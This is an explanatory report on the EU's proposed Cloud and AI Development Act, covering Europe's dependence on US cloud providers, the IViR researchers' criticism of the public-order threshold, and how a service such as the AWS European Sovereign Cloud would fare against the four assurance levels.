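# The University of Amsterdam researchers' criticism of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

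## Europe's dependence on US cloud providers and the law proposed to reduce it

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026, partly to make Europe less dependent on cloud providers from outside the EU. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR) argued that the act would not secure digital autonomy, roughly the ability of European states and institutions to run and control their digital services without depending on decisions made elsewhere. They added that it could even stop public bodies from deliberately choosing a European provider.

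The argument appears in two publications. One is an IViR position paper, "The EU's Proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act", by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Kristina Irion, Anushka Mittal, Laurens Naudts and Charis Papaevangelou, who write in the subtitle that this is not the industrial policy Europe needs. It covers the proposal broadly, from AI promotion and data centres to public purchasing and open source software. The university published a summary of it, *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), on 13 November. The other is *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Irion, which the organisation Open Future published on 3 November. It deals only with Title IV of the proposal, which grades cloud services and sets rules for the public bodies that buy them. The two publications reach much the same verdict on Title IV, but because Irion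 co-wrote both, they do not independently confirm each other.

### What the cloud is, and why AI needs it

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over a network, as needed, from a company that runs the machines. A ministry that once kept its own servers can instead rent a hundred in the morning and return them that evening.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, classifies cloud services by what the customer gets. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives examples of each type in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). An infrastructure service supplies processing, storage and networking, for example a virtual machine on which the customer installs an operating system. A platform service, such as Microsoft's Azure App Service, supplies tools that developers use to build and run their own programs. An application service is finished software, such as an office suite, a file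 manager or a videoconferencing program.

These services are often built on one another. A town council may buy its file manager from a Dutch company that rents its servers from Amazon, and not know that Amazon is involved. The provider can therefore be European at one layer and American at another, which is one reason any legal definition of a European cloud has many criteria.

AI has made cloud computing harder to do without. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes high-performance computers that few organisations own. Running a trained model is less demanding, and a small one can run on an ordinary computer, but a large one still needs powerful servers. An organisation that does not want to rent those servers has to buy and maintain them, which is expensive and makes it harder to change plans later. The Commission worries that Europe has too few data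 centres to meet demand, so European companies send important work through American infrastructure.

### How large the dependence is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the leading hyperscalers, or very large cloud providers. According to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market. The share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since.

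The market research firm Synergy had published the same series a year earlier, in *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). It shows that European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, which the memorandum's short account omits. Their share still halved because the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each hold 2% of the market.

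These percentages are Synergy's estimates for infrastructure, platform and privately hosted cloud services, and they leave out most finished applications. Synergy also counts the United Kingdom, one of the two largest national markets, as part of Europe, so its "European" providers are not quite the same group as the Commission's "EU" providers. The numbers also change between editions. In *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022), Synergy reported that the European share had fallen from 27% to 13% and that the three leaders held 72%. A parliamentary briefing by Marcelin (2025), *Cloud and AI development act*, puts the three leaders' share at 65%, a figure from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness. In all of these estimates, three American companies hold about two thirds of the market or more.

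The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) attributes much of the American providers' lead to an early start. Amazon set up its cloud business in 2002, and commercial cloud services became popular from 2008. The US government was an important early customer, and in 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon a $600 million contract. When European demand grew rapidly between 2017 and 2021, American firms won most of the new business. European providers mostly served their home markets, and either specialised in customers with strict privacy demands or partnered with the hyperscalers. Some telecoms companies became, in effect, resellers of American services.

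The Commission now wants to use public purchasing in Europe's favour too. It aims to raise European providers' market share to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, was sceptical that European providers could regain market share even before CADA was proposed. He estimates that American providers invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter. European providers' 15% share of the €61 billion market was worth about €9 billion in 2024, so American providers invest more in three months than all European providers together earned from the cloud that year.

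### The €264 billion figure

The EU spends €264 billion a year on predominantly US IT products and services, according to the university's summary. This figure appears in nearly every discussion of the subject, and EU officials used almost the same words in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push Balancing Autonomy With Openness*. The figure comes from *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French consultancy Asterès, as Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* correctly notes. Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy IT, commissioned the study.

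Asterès first looked at trade statistics but abandoned them because much of the computer services business books its sales in Ireland for tax reasons. This makes the EU appear to be a large exporter, with a surplus of $225 billion in 2022, of which Ireland accounts for $194 billion. The consultancy instead interviewed the IT chiefs of six large French companies and estimated from their answers that large firms spend about 2.2% of turnover on cloud services and software. It assumed half that rate for small firms, arrived at €66 billion for France, and used France's share of the EU economy to scale the result up to roughly €400 billion. The interviewees said that about 83% of the money went to American companies, which makes €330 billion. Asterès then estimated that 80% of the value of those services, or €264 billion, arises in the United States.

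Asterès partly admits that its method is weak, describing the 80% as the least certain of its inputs because the interviewees had no precise data on it. It checked its €400 billion figure against outside estimates of the European cloud and software market, but these range from €300 billion to €550 billion, so they support little more than the order of magnitude. The figure still comes up regularly in the debate. At a French parliamentary hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), the committee's chairman told Cigref's head that the study had come up often and asked him to explain how it worked.

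Asterès's figure is a rough estimate of what European companies pay into the American economy for cloud services and software of every kind. The usual paraphrase also gets this scope wrong, by attributing the spending to "the EU" and calling it "mostly" American. Asterès counted only the American share, and it left out households and public administrations. The latter omission matters more in a debate about public procurement. The inclusion of all software helps explain why the sum is more than four times Synergy's figure for the entire European cloud market. The estimate has no bearing on how much European governments depend on American providers or what CADA could redirect.

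### Access, interruption and lock-in

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a concern because of particular things that could go wrong, and these need different remedies. The dependence is not harmful in itself, and Europe accepts it for many other imports.

One concern about this dependence is foreign access to data. The Commission's memorandum refers to extraterritorial laws, which bind a company wherever in the world its data or subsidiaries are. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, identifies the US CLOUD Act as the main one. Congress passed it in March 2018 to end a dispute over a US warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft had argued that the warrant did not apply to a server in Dublin, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. The CLOUD Act reversed that result by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession,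 custody, or control", whether the data are stored inside or outside the United States.

Investigators who want the contents of an account must get a warrant from an American judge by showing probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime. They serve the warrant on the provider, which then retrieves the data, even if they are stored in Frankfurt. No European court or authority need take part. Since the test is whether the company can get at the data, storing everything in Europe does not put it out of reach of a warrant, and using a European subsidiary does so only if the American parent has no way of obtaining what the subsidiary holds. Under EU data protection law, however, a foreign court order is not sufficient grounds for a transfer unless an international agreement backs it, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other.

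The US CLOUD Act lets American agencies obtain data from European servers only through legal process in each case, which the provider can contest. The Act also adds no duty to decrypt, so a provider has little of use to hand over if the customer encrypts its files and alone holds the keys, although many cloud services have to read data in order to process it. European providers can also come under US jurisdiction if they do enough business in the United States.

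A separate danger is that US providers could be forced to interrupt service. US sanctions forbid American companies to deal with listed people or organisations, regardless of contracts, and the list can change overnight. Lawfare uses the common nickname for the result, a "kill switch". There has been one real, though disputed, case. In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged having been in contact with the court during the process that ended in the official's disconnection. In either version, an American decision led to one official losing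 his account, while the court as a whole stayed online. European governments took notice, and WireByte's *EU Aims for Tech Sovereignty, Faces Buyer Complexity* (2026) still cites the episode as background to the Commission's plans.

Encryption cannot prevent a cloud service from being interrupted, so customers need a provider that can keep the service running after a foreign parent company or a foreign software supplier withdraws.

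Lock-in is the most ordinary of the three risks and probably the one that most public bodies encounter first. An organisation builds its programs around one provider's databases and login systems and trains its staff to use them. After some years, leaving costs more than staying, even when prices rise. According to the impact assessment, providers pushed customers from installed licences to cloud subscriptions; Microsoft's Office 365 grew from about 60 million monthly users in 2015 to 200 million in 2019. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, already requires providers to let customers switch. The Commission thinks this makes it possible to leave a provider but does not create better alternatives.

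A public body that replaces a large American supplier with a large European one removes some of its exposure to foreign law but does not reduce lock-in, because a European monopolist could lock in its customers just as firmly. The IViR researchers are concerned about both risks. Their objections are easier to weigh if the two are kept separate, since a rule that fails against one may work against the other.

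### Two earlier attempts

Europe has tried before to define a trustworthy cloud. France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 as a federation in which many providers would adopt common rules and technical standards, so that customers could combine their services and move between them. It was not meant to build a European rival to Amazon. But the American hyperscalers joined as well, and Scaleway, a French provider and founding member, left in 2021. The federation also had no power to make anyone buy anything. Gaia-X still exists, and in *Why the Cloud and AI Development Act Needs Trust, Governance and Interoperability* it welcomes CADA as an important step.

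The other attempt, which came closer to law, was an EU-wide cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS, which ENISA has been preparing since 2019. Some drafts went beyond technical security and required providers seeking the highest grade to have their headquarters in the EU and be protected from non-EU law. France, which had similar rules at home, wanted these requirements. The Netherlands and several other northern countries objected that they would exclude American suppliers for political reasons in the name of cybersecurity. ENISA dropped the requirements from its spring 2024 draft, but the dispute continued, and no version of the certificate had been adopted when the Commission proposed CADA two years later. An analysis for the European Parliament (2025) recommended restoring the sovereignty requirements.

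The Commission has concluded from this that a cybersecurity certificate is the wrong instrument for questions of foreign control. It has moved those questions into CADA, and work on a technical EUCS is to resume separately. The disagreement about how far to exclude American companies now continues over CADA.

### What the proposal contains

On the supply side, CADA would support research and the adoption of cloud and AI, and simplify the building of data centres, with the aim of tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. On the demand side, the core of the dispute, it would grade cloud services on four Union assurance levels according to how well they are shielded from non-EU control. Member states would assess which level each public activity needs, and contracting authorities, the public bodies that buy under EU procurement law, would choose services accordingly.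 CADA would also promote open source software and joint purchasing. The law firm CMS, in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, sees the grading as a shift from judging how a cloud service operates to judging who controls it.

CADA is still a proposal. It follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the national governments, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Each can amend the text, and both must approve identical wording before CADA can take effect. As a regulation, it would then apply directly in every member state without national laws to implement it. The governments that disagreed over the cloud certificate all have a vote in the Council, which decides by qualified majority. Passing the law requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65%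 of the EU's population, while at least four governments representing more than 35% can block it.

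## Deciding how sensitive a public service is

Under Article 29 of CADA, national governments decide which assurance level each public use of the cloud needs. EU institutions and agencies do the same for their own activities.

### From an activity to a required level

The European Commission's proposal sets the deadline for the first assessment one year after CADA enters into force, the same day the rules start to apply. Governments would then repeat it at least every two years. The Commission expects the first assessments in 2029.

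A government first lists the public activities that use or will use cloud services and that contribute to "the preservation of public order". These activities must fall within the sectors in the annexes to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive (such as energy, transport, health and drinking water), or within national and internal security, external borders, defence, justice or law enforcement. An activity in one of these fields must still contribute to public order. For example, a hospital canteen is part of the health sector, but few people would argue that its booking system helps preserve public order.

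The government then chooses level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity on its list. It has to consider at least:

- how sensitive, critical and extensive the data are, and what risks they create for the people they describe;
- the risk that a foreign state or company obtains the data in breach of EU law, and what that would do to public order;
- the risk that the service stops working, and what that would do to public order.

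Article 29 leaves it to the Commission to supply a method and templates for turning these considerations into a level. The Commission would do this through implementing acts, which are binding detailed rules that it adopts with the involvement of a committee of national representatives. The method must specify how governments use the highest level for the most critical activities, including defence.

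Governments send their results to the Commission within three months and indicate where they departed from its method. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, the assessment remains a matter for the member states. But if the Commission considers a level inappropriate, it can set another one through an implementing act. On a literal reading, this power covers only activities for which a government has already chosen a level, so the Commission could not use it to set a level for an activity that a government left off its list.

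Under Article 30, the result determines which services authorities may buy. For a listed activity, they may buy only services recognised at level 2, 3 or 4. For everything else, they use level 1. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that, with very narrow exceptions, providers need level 1 to sell to the public sector at all. Providers assess themselves for level 1, while the higher levels require an independent audit. Levels 3 and 4 also generally exclude providers under non-EU control.

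An authority can depart from these rules if no suitable recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. If an assessment shows that an activity must move to another service, the government has at most twelve months to move it.

Article 29 grades activities, but Article 30 addresses authorities "whose activities have been identified" as contributing to public order. Read strictly, Article 30 might require a city with one sensitive system to buy all its cloud services at a higher level. The European Commission does not seem to intend this, since its impact assessment describes the measure as targeting critical uses rather than whole authorities. The assessment gives the example of a fictitious public water company. Its billing, payroll and stock management are candidates for level 1, while the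 systems that monitor the water and give early warning of problems are candidates for levels 2 to 4.

### Why the test is public order

CADA's list of definitions does not include "public order", although much in the Act depends on the term. The concept has a long history in EU law, where the English version of the treaties usually calls it "public policy". A member state may invoke it as a ground for restricting the free movement of goods, services or capital.

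The EU's Court of Justice interprets this ground strictly. In *Église de Scientologie* (2000), a case about French controls on foreign investment, it held that a state can rely on public policy only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and not for purely economic ends. Germany met the test in *Omega* (2004), where it had banned a laser game for offending human dignity by simulating killing. Hungary failed a similar test in *Xella* (2023), where it had tried to secure local supplies for builders by blocking a foreign-owned group from buying a gravel company.

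CADA's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, use the term more broadly. They give economic security risks as an example of a public order concern. The dangers they list include sabotage and espionage, but also vendor lock-in and monopoly pricing that damages public finances. Monopoly pricing alone seems unlikely to pass the Court's test. However, that test comes from national exceptions to the treaties, so it is only a guide to how the Court would read the same words in an EU regulation. Recitals can influence that reading but do not create obligations themselves.

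Trade law helps explain the choice of this test. The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members open many of their public contracts to each other's suppliers and promise not to discriminate against them. A European authority therefore needs an exception to exclude American-controlled companies from a contract that the agreement covers. The agreement has one for defence and national security, but it would be hard to apply to a hospital or a water company. Article III:2(a) offers a wider exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety", as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

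Recital 64 of CADA cites the trade exception in Article III:2(a) and concludes that authorities whose activities are on a government's list should "therefore" buy only at levels 2 to 4. The Commission evidently drafted the threshold with that exception in mind.

It is less clear whether trade law was the reason for this choice, because the recitals also justify the system as proportionate, on the grounds that most public services do not need the highest levels. A difference between the impact assessment and Article 29 suggests that trade law mattered a good deal. The assessment defines critical uses as those whose disruption would affect "operational autonomy or public order", while Article 29 keeps only public order. Of the two, only public order is a ground for an exception in the procurement agreement. This is an inference from the drafting, and the recitals do not give trade law as a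 reason.

### Four services in one city

The example of an invented city illustrates how the threshold and the criteria work together. The city runs a library website, provides office software to its schools, pays housing and other benefits, and operates an emergency dispatch centre. It would not normally make the legal assessment itself. Instead, it could look up its services in a list of application types and their minimum levels, which the Commission expects national and regional authorities to produce. The levels suggested here are only illustrative.

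The library website is easy to classify. It shows opening hours and lets people search the catalogue, and a week-long outage would annoy readers but not threaten public order. It resembles the tourism campaigns and event management that WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives as examples of level 1 activities.

Emergency dispatch is at the other extreme. Police calls fall under internal security and ambulance calls under health, and the Commission's explanatory memorandum mentions emergency management as something the assessments should protect. The system holds callers' locations and medical details, and a ten-minute outage could lead to deaths. A foreign government's ability to switch it off would be a serious risk, so a national government might well choose level 3. If no dispatch software on the market met that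 level, the city would have to rely on one of the exceptions.

Benefit payments are harder to classify. The city holds data on the income, illnesses and family circumstances of thousands of people, many of whom could not pay their rent if the money stopped for a month. By the three criteria, the payments seem to need at least level 2, but they may not pass the threshold. The NIS2 annex lists central and regional public administration and lets each country decide whether to include local government. One national government might therefore list all benefit payments, while another lists the pensions that a ministry pays and omits the housing benefit that a city pays.

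The schools' office software would almost certainly stay at level 1. It contains pupils' marks, messages to parents and perhaps notes on learning difficulties, but the sensitivity of this data hardly matters because education is in neither NIS2 annex and is not one of the other fields in Article 29. Yet Recital 24 of the same proposal names education, alongside healthcare, as a sector that processes "critical data", and calls for more use of European cloud providers there to strengthen the EU's autonomy. For schools, this is only an aim of CADA's support programmes and does not bring a higher assurance level.

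### Where the 70% and 10% come from

The Commission's impact assessment assumes that 70% of public-sector cloud uses would require level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are closed to non-EU providers, but an American-owned provider can still qualify for level 2 if it takes enough precautions. If the assumption is right, American companies could continue to compete for about 90% of uses.

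These are percentages of "use cases", roughly the separate tasks for which a public body uses cloud services, such as payroll or incident response, and not of contracts, spending or data. A ministry's email system and a small app for booking meeting rooms could each count as one use case, so the top 10% might account for much more or much less than 10% of spending.

The Commission based its assumption on discussions with three public authorities, which represent about 200 bodies at regional, national and European level. It compares these with an estimated 6,400 public bodies in the most critical NIS2 sectors. To reach that rough total, it took the 160,000 organisations under NIS2, used a French figure to estimate that 20% of them are essential entities in those sectors, and assumed that 20% of these are public.

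The Commission also compared its percentages with SecNumCloud, France's scheme for trusted cloud services. The designers of SecNumCloud estimated that about 10% of public-sector uses need even more protection than it offers. They intended it for between a fifth and a quarter of the rest, or 18% to 22.5% of the total. The Commission took its 20% for level 2 from this range, so the comparison offers little independent support for that figure. The Commission also acknowledges that the French criteria differ from CADA's. In its impact assessment, it mentions Poland and Italy as well, but claims only that the broad orders of magnitude fit.

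The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave this one a positive opinion at the third attempt but asked for a better discussion of how representative the percentages are (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2026). According to the annexes to the impact assessment, the Commission responded by adding "a clarifying sentence".

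The sample probably overstates the share of sensitive systems, because all of the roughly 200 bodies belong to highly critical sectors, where one would expect that share to be unusually large. Across the whole public sector, which includes museums, schools and parks departments, the share at level 1 could well be higher than 70%. The percentages are also a planning assumption. CADA does not oblige governments to match them, and a cautious government could list far more activities than a relaxed one.

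### What stays below the threshold

Warso and Irion argue that the public order threshold effectively exempts the 70% of activities at level 1 from assessment under the criteria in Article 29. Once a government decides that school software does not contribute to public order, it does not have to ask how much the schools depend on one foreign company or how they would manage without it.

The wording leaves a little more room than this suggests, because the criteria apply to the risk assessment as a whole. A conscientious government could therefore use them when deciding which activities belong on the list. That might bring in some borderline cases in health or transport, but not in education or culture, which are outside the permitted fields. The objection is strongest for ordinary, widely used services whose failure in any one place would be a nuisance, but which together may depend very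 heavily on a few suppliers.

Warso and Irion also object that CADA presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information security risk. Information security is mainly about whether outsiders can read or alter data and whether a system keeps running, and the criteria in Article 29 closely match those concerns. Dependence also involves prices, bargaining power and the practical ability to leave. A school system might use the same American office suite for twenty years without a leak or serious outage, and by then find it almost impossible to switch.

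A comparison of the Commission's own texts supports the researchers' criticism. The recitals include lock-in and monopoly pricing among the risks to public order, but none of the criteria in Article 29 covers either. The impact assessment described a risk of disruption "due to dependence on a single or limited number" of non-EU providers. Article 29 keeps the disruption but drops the reference to dependence. Governments need only consider, during the assessment, whether it would be appropriate to use several suppliers, and they can decide against it.

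The Commission's best reply, in the annexes to its impact assessment, is that sovereignty is more than cybersecurity. The provider of a technically excellent cloud service can still be legally obliged to obey a foreign court. This reply is fair for two of the dangers of dependence, foreign access and interruption, because Article 29 deals with both and an ordinary security check would not look at who controls the provider. But the reply does not address lock-in, so the objection stands on that point.

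Warso and Irion recommend removing the public order threshold or, at a minimum, defining it broadly. There are good arguments for keeping it narrow, most obviously cost. The Commission estimates that moving every application at levels 2, 3 and 4 in the 6,400 critical public bodies to a sovereign service would cost €86.3 billion. It regards this as a maximum, and thinks it more plausible that all level 4 applications and about half of those at level 3 would move over three years. Still, if costs rose in proportion, the maximum would increase by nearly €29 billion for every additional ten percentage points of uses above level 1.

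Supply is limited too, and the impact assessment warns governments against requiring services "that don't exist (yet)". If governments suddenly put thousands more activities at level 3 and had twelve months to move them, many authorities would probably use the exceptions, and the requirement would seem to have little effect. Public bodies welcomed, among other things, the plan's clarity on how to protect "highly critical use cases", according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

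The trade argument also supports a narrow test, at least for levels 3 and 4. The procurement agreement allows only measures necessary to protect public order, and the EU would find it much easier to defend excluding American companies from emergency dispatch than from school word processing. Removing the threshold would mean giving up the exception that the exclusion relies on. A very broad definition would keep the exception in name but invite the accusation that the EU was using public order as a cover for industrial policy. The Commission's stated aim of raising European providers' market share would strengthen that accusation.

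These arguments apply much less to assessing dependence than to excluding suppliers, and the threshold currently controls both. The procurement agreement does not stop a government from examining how dependent its schools are on one supplier, or from responding with measures that treat all companies alike, such as a tested plan for leaving a supplier, open file formats or a second supplier. CADA could require governments to assess all their major cloud uses for dependence, and reserve levels 3 and 4 for public order.

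The Commission estimates that even the narrower risk assessment would need ten full-time staff the first time, because few officials have experience of the task and several ministries would need to cooperate.

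## Testing a cloud provider against the four assurance levels

Once a government has chosen a level for a public activity, the authority concerned needs to know which cloud services reach that level. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), Annex II contains the criteria and Annex III lists the evidence auditors should ask for. Recognition applies to a particular service, so one company could offer virtual machines at level 2 and email at level 1.

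### What each level requires

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Equipment and staff | Equipment in the EU, unless the public body requires otherwise; no rule on staff | Equipment and staff in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Customer data | Only in the EU, including metadata and telemetry, unless the public body requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data only in the EU, without exception |
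| Citizenship | No rule | EU citizens available if the public body requires them | All staff EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None, but state-of-the-art standards | EU certificate, at least "substantial" | As level 2 | EU certificate, at least "high" |
| AI training | No rule | No use of data generated by using the service to train AI operated by a non-EU state or entity | As level 2 | As level 2 |
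| Third-country control | Allowed, unless the home country demands early reports of software vulnerabilities | Allowed, if measures prevent foreign interference, access, disruption and sanctions | Excluded, unless the Commission has recognised the country; level 2 measures then apply | Excluded |
| Support | Allowed outside the EU, with safeguards | Only in the EU | Only in the EU, by EU residents and by outside firms free of third-country control | As level 3 |
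| Software supply chain | No general rule | List of components; blocks on remote interference; audits of security-relevant foreign code; migration plan | As level 2 | List of components; no non-EU control over how the software develops |

The EU certificate does not exist yet. In the meantime, national certificates count, and where a country has none, the provider must show that it meets the highest standards under EU law.

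The levels are cumulative, so a service that fails a level 2 criterion cannot reach level 3 or 4. A level 4 service must also meet the level 3 criteria, so its non-sensitive data must stay in the EU unless the public body chooses otherwise, even though the table's level 4 entry covers only sensitive data.

Many of the requirements in the table concern location, and a large company can meet those by paying for European data centres and staff. The requirements on control, support and software are harder to meet because they depend on who owns the provider and who writes its software.

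CADA takes its definition of control from the European Defence Fund regulation, where it means the ability to exercise a decisive influence on a company, directly or through other companies. Under Annex III, an auditor traces the shareholders up to the ultimate owners and checks who appoints the directors and who can block strategic decisions. Loans and long supply contracts also matter if they give someone as much power as shares would. The provider must name every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, but this threshold applies only to disclosure. A Munich company with German directors and staff is still under third-country control if an American group owns it.

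At level 1, foreign control is a problem only if the provider's home country makes companies report software vulnerabilities to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government that learns of a flaw early could use it for espionage. China introduced this requirement in 2021, so Chinese-owned providers would probably fail even level 1, while American ones should pass.

### An American subsidiary: the AWS European Sovereign Cloud

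"Sovereign cloud" is a marketing term for many different arrangements. One of the most ambitious American versions is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened in January 2026. In a sponsored presentation in November, AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud described customers already building on it (Help Net Security, *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, 2026).

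Its first data centres are in Germany. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a German parent company has three German subsidiaries: one employs the staff, one owns the infrastructure, and one holds the digital certificates that authenticate the cloud's systems. Customers in the EU sign contracts with another Amazon company, in Luxembourg. The cloud's accounts and billing are separate from the rest of AWS, but Amazon remains the ultimate owner.

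**Level 1.** The AWS companies are established in the EU, and their equipment is there too. AWS promises that only its operators in the EU can access customer content and "customer-created metadata". CADA also covers telemetry, the data a service collects about its own use and performance, so AWS would have to show that this stays in the EU too, which should not be difficult. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* considers level 1 broadly achievable for the large American providers in their existing European regions. AWS might therefore not need its special cloud to compete for the roughly 70% of public uses that the Commission expects at this level.

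**Level 2.** By its own account, AWS meets several of the additional criteria. EU residents run daily operations and provide support from within the EU. Level 2 requires EU citizens only if the customer asks for them, and AWS is gradually moving to a workforce of only EU citizens. AWS would also need a suitable cybersecurity certificate and contracts that rule out the forbidden kinds of AI training.

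The criteria on staff and software are harder to apply. Annex III counts as personnel everyone who supports the "delivery, administration, security, availability, or operation" of the service. An auditor could read this as covering the engineers elsewhere in Amazon who write the software and its security fixes, not all of whom are in the EU. A narrower reading, which seems closer to the rule's purpose, would include only the people who run the service.

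The provider also needs a migration plan in case a non-EU software supplier fails or the supplier's government imposes restrictions. For AWS's German companies, that supplier is their parent company. Annex III requires a tested alternative or, if no equivalent exists, a solution with "minimal viable functionality". IT Europa reports that authorised staff will keep access to a copy of the source code in case of global disruption, which would partly address this requirement. But it is unclear whether running a copy of the same software counts as migrating to an alternative.

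AWS's chances of meeting level 2 depend mainly on the hardest criterion, point 2.1(g), which requires a foreign-controlled provider to prevent its owner and its owner's government from interfering.

Amazon's ownership rules the service out of level 3, however many EU citizens it employs. The exception is for providers from an "associated third country" that the Commission has recognised. (Annex II attributes this power to Article 19, but it is in Article 18, evidently a drafting error.) Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) suggests that American companies with European sovereign structures may reach level 2 "or potentially level 3, depending on implementation". On the current wording, however, the service could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognised the United States or Amazon gave up control.

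**Level 4.** The same ownership rule applies without any exception, and Amazon's control of the software would be a further reason for failure.

A good security record does not change these results. In September 2026 AWS announced that NATO had approved its services for information classified as NATO Restricted, after an evaluation by Spain's national cryptology centre, the CCN (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). The approval is useful evidence that AWS can protect information from outsiders. But the United States is a member of NATO, so NATO had little reason to test whether AWS could protect information from the American government.

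### Whether level 2 can keep American law out

Point 2.1(g) requires "legal, technical and organisational measures" to ensure that:

- the foreign owner does not use its control to restrict the provider's ability to deliver the service;
- no foreign state or company can access customer data;
- no foreign state or company can interrupt or degrade the service;
- the owner's control does not oblige the provider to apply foreign sanctions, unless they are legitimate under EU or national law.

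Under the text, the measures must ensure that access and disruption are "prevented", so, read literally, reducing the risk is not enough. Annex III sets an even stricter standard, under which the provider should be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request. The provider should also inform the public body of any request and confirm that it refused.

The CLOUD Act, by contrast, applies to data in Europe that American companies control. A court may order a parent company to hand over that data, so the question is whether its subsidiary can make itself unable to do so.

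AWS's answer is largely technical. It can respond to legal requests only where it is technically able to, and it has designed many of its core services so that its staff cannot read customer data. These include its virtual machines, which run on specialised hardware and software called the Nitro System. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company that AWS hired, reviewed the design and found no way for AWS staff to read content on those machines. AWS also reports that, since it began publishing this figure in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States.

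How well encryption protects data from foreign court orders depends on the service. Suppose an American court orders Amazon to produce a German ministry's files. If only the ministry holds the encryption keys, Amazon can hand over only encrypted data. This is strong protection in practice, but it may not satisfy Annex III, under which the provider should be unable to comply even with a request for encrypted data.

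A service that has to read the files, for example to search them or summarise them with AI, is harder to protect. AWS claims only that "many" of its core systems keep its operators out. Where operators could obtain the data, protection depends on European employees refusing to do so. EU data protection law would often give them good grounds to refuse. The shareholders of a German limited company can dismiss its managing directors and give them binding instructions, but cannot lawfully order them to break the law.

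Still, the parent would be under pressure from an American court and have considerable influence over the people refusing. One of the European cloud's two managing directors also heads AWS sales in Germany and central Europe. An advisory board provides "expertise and accountability" on sovereignty. It has three Amazon employees and two independent members, according to Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe*. All five are EU citizens, and AWS says the board must act in the European cloud's interest, but that duty is different from a power to overrule the owner.

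Amazon could also, in theory, be forced to issue a software update that gives access the old version did not. Level 2 is meant to address this through source code audits and controls on remote features, including those that arrive in updates. But a large cloud service changes constantly, so an audit of last month's code is of little use for judging today's unless someone also checks each change. Annex III does call for evidence of such checks.

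Marko Teklic, an ICT solutions coordinator cited in InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), shares the campaigners' doubts. He notes that American courts can require parent companies to produce data held by subsidiaries, so the separate German company might not be legally sufficient. In June 2025 Microsoft's French director of public and legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data held by Microsoft would never go to the US authorities without French agreement, though he added that this had never happened.

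The law firm CMS is less worried, writing that the practical impact of laws such as the CLOUD Act is generally thought to be limited by legal safeguards and the small number of publicly reported cases. Together with AWS's record of no disclosures, this is good reason to think that access is unlikely in any given year, but it is much weaker evidence that access is impossible, which "prevented" seems to require.

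Interruption raises a similar problem. Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe* states that the cloud can continue indefinitely even if it loses its connection to the outside world. This is convincing if a cable is cut, but less so if the US bans Amazon from supplying the German companies. The machines would still run, but the staff in Europe would have to find and repair security flaws in Amazon's software without Amazon's help. If they could not keep up, the service would gradually get worse, which level 2 is also meant to prevent.

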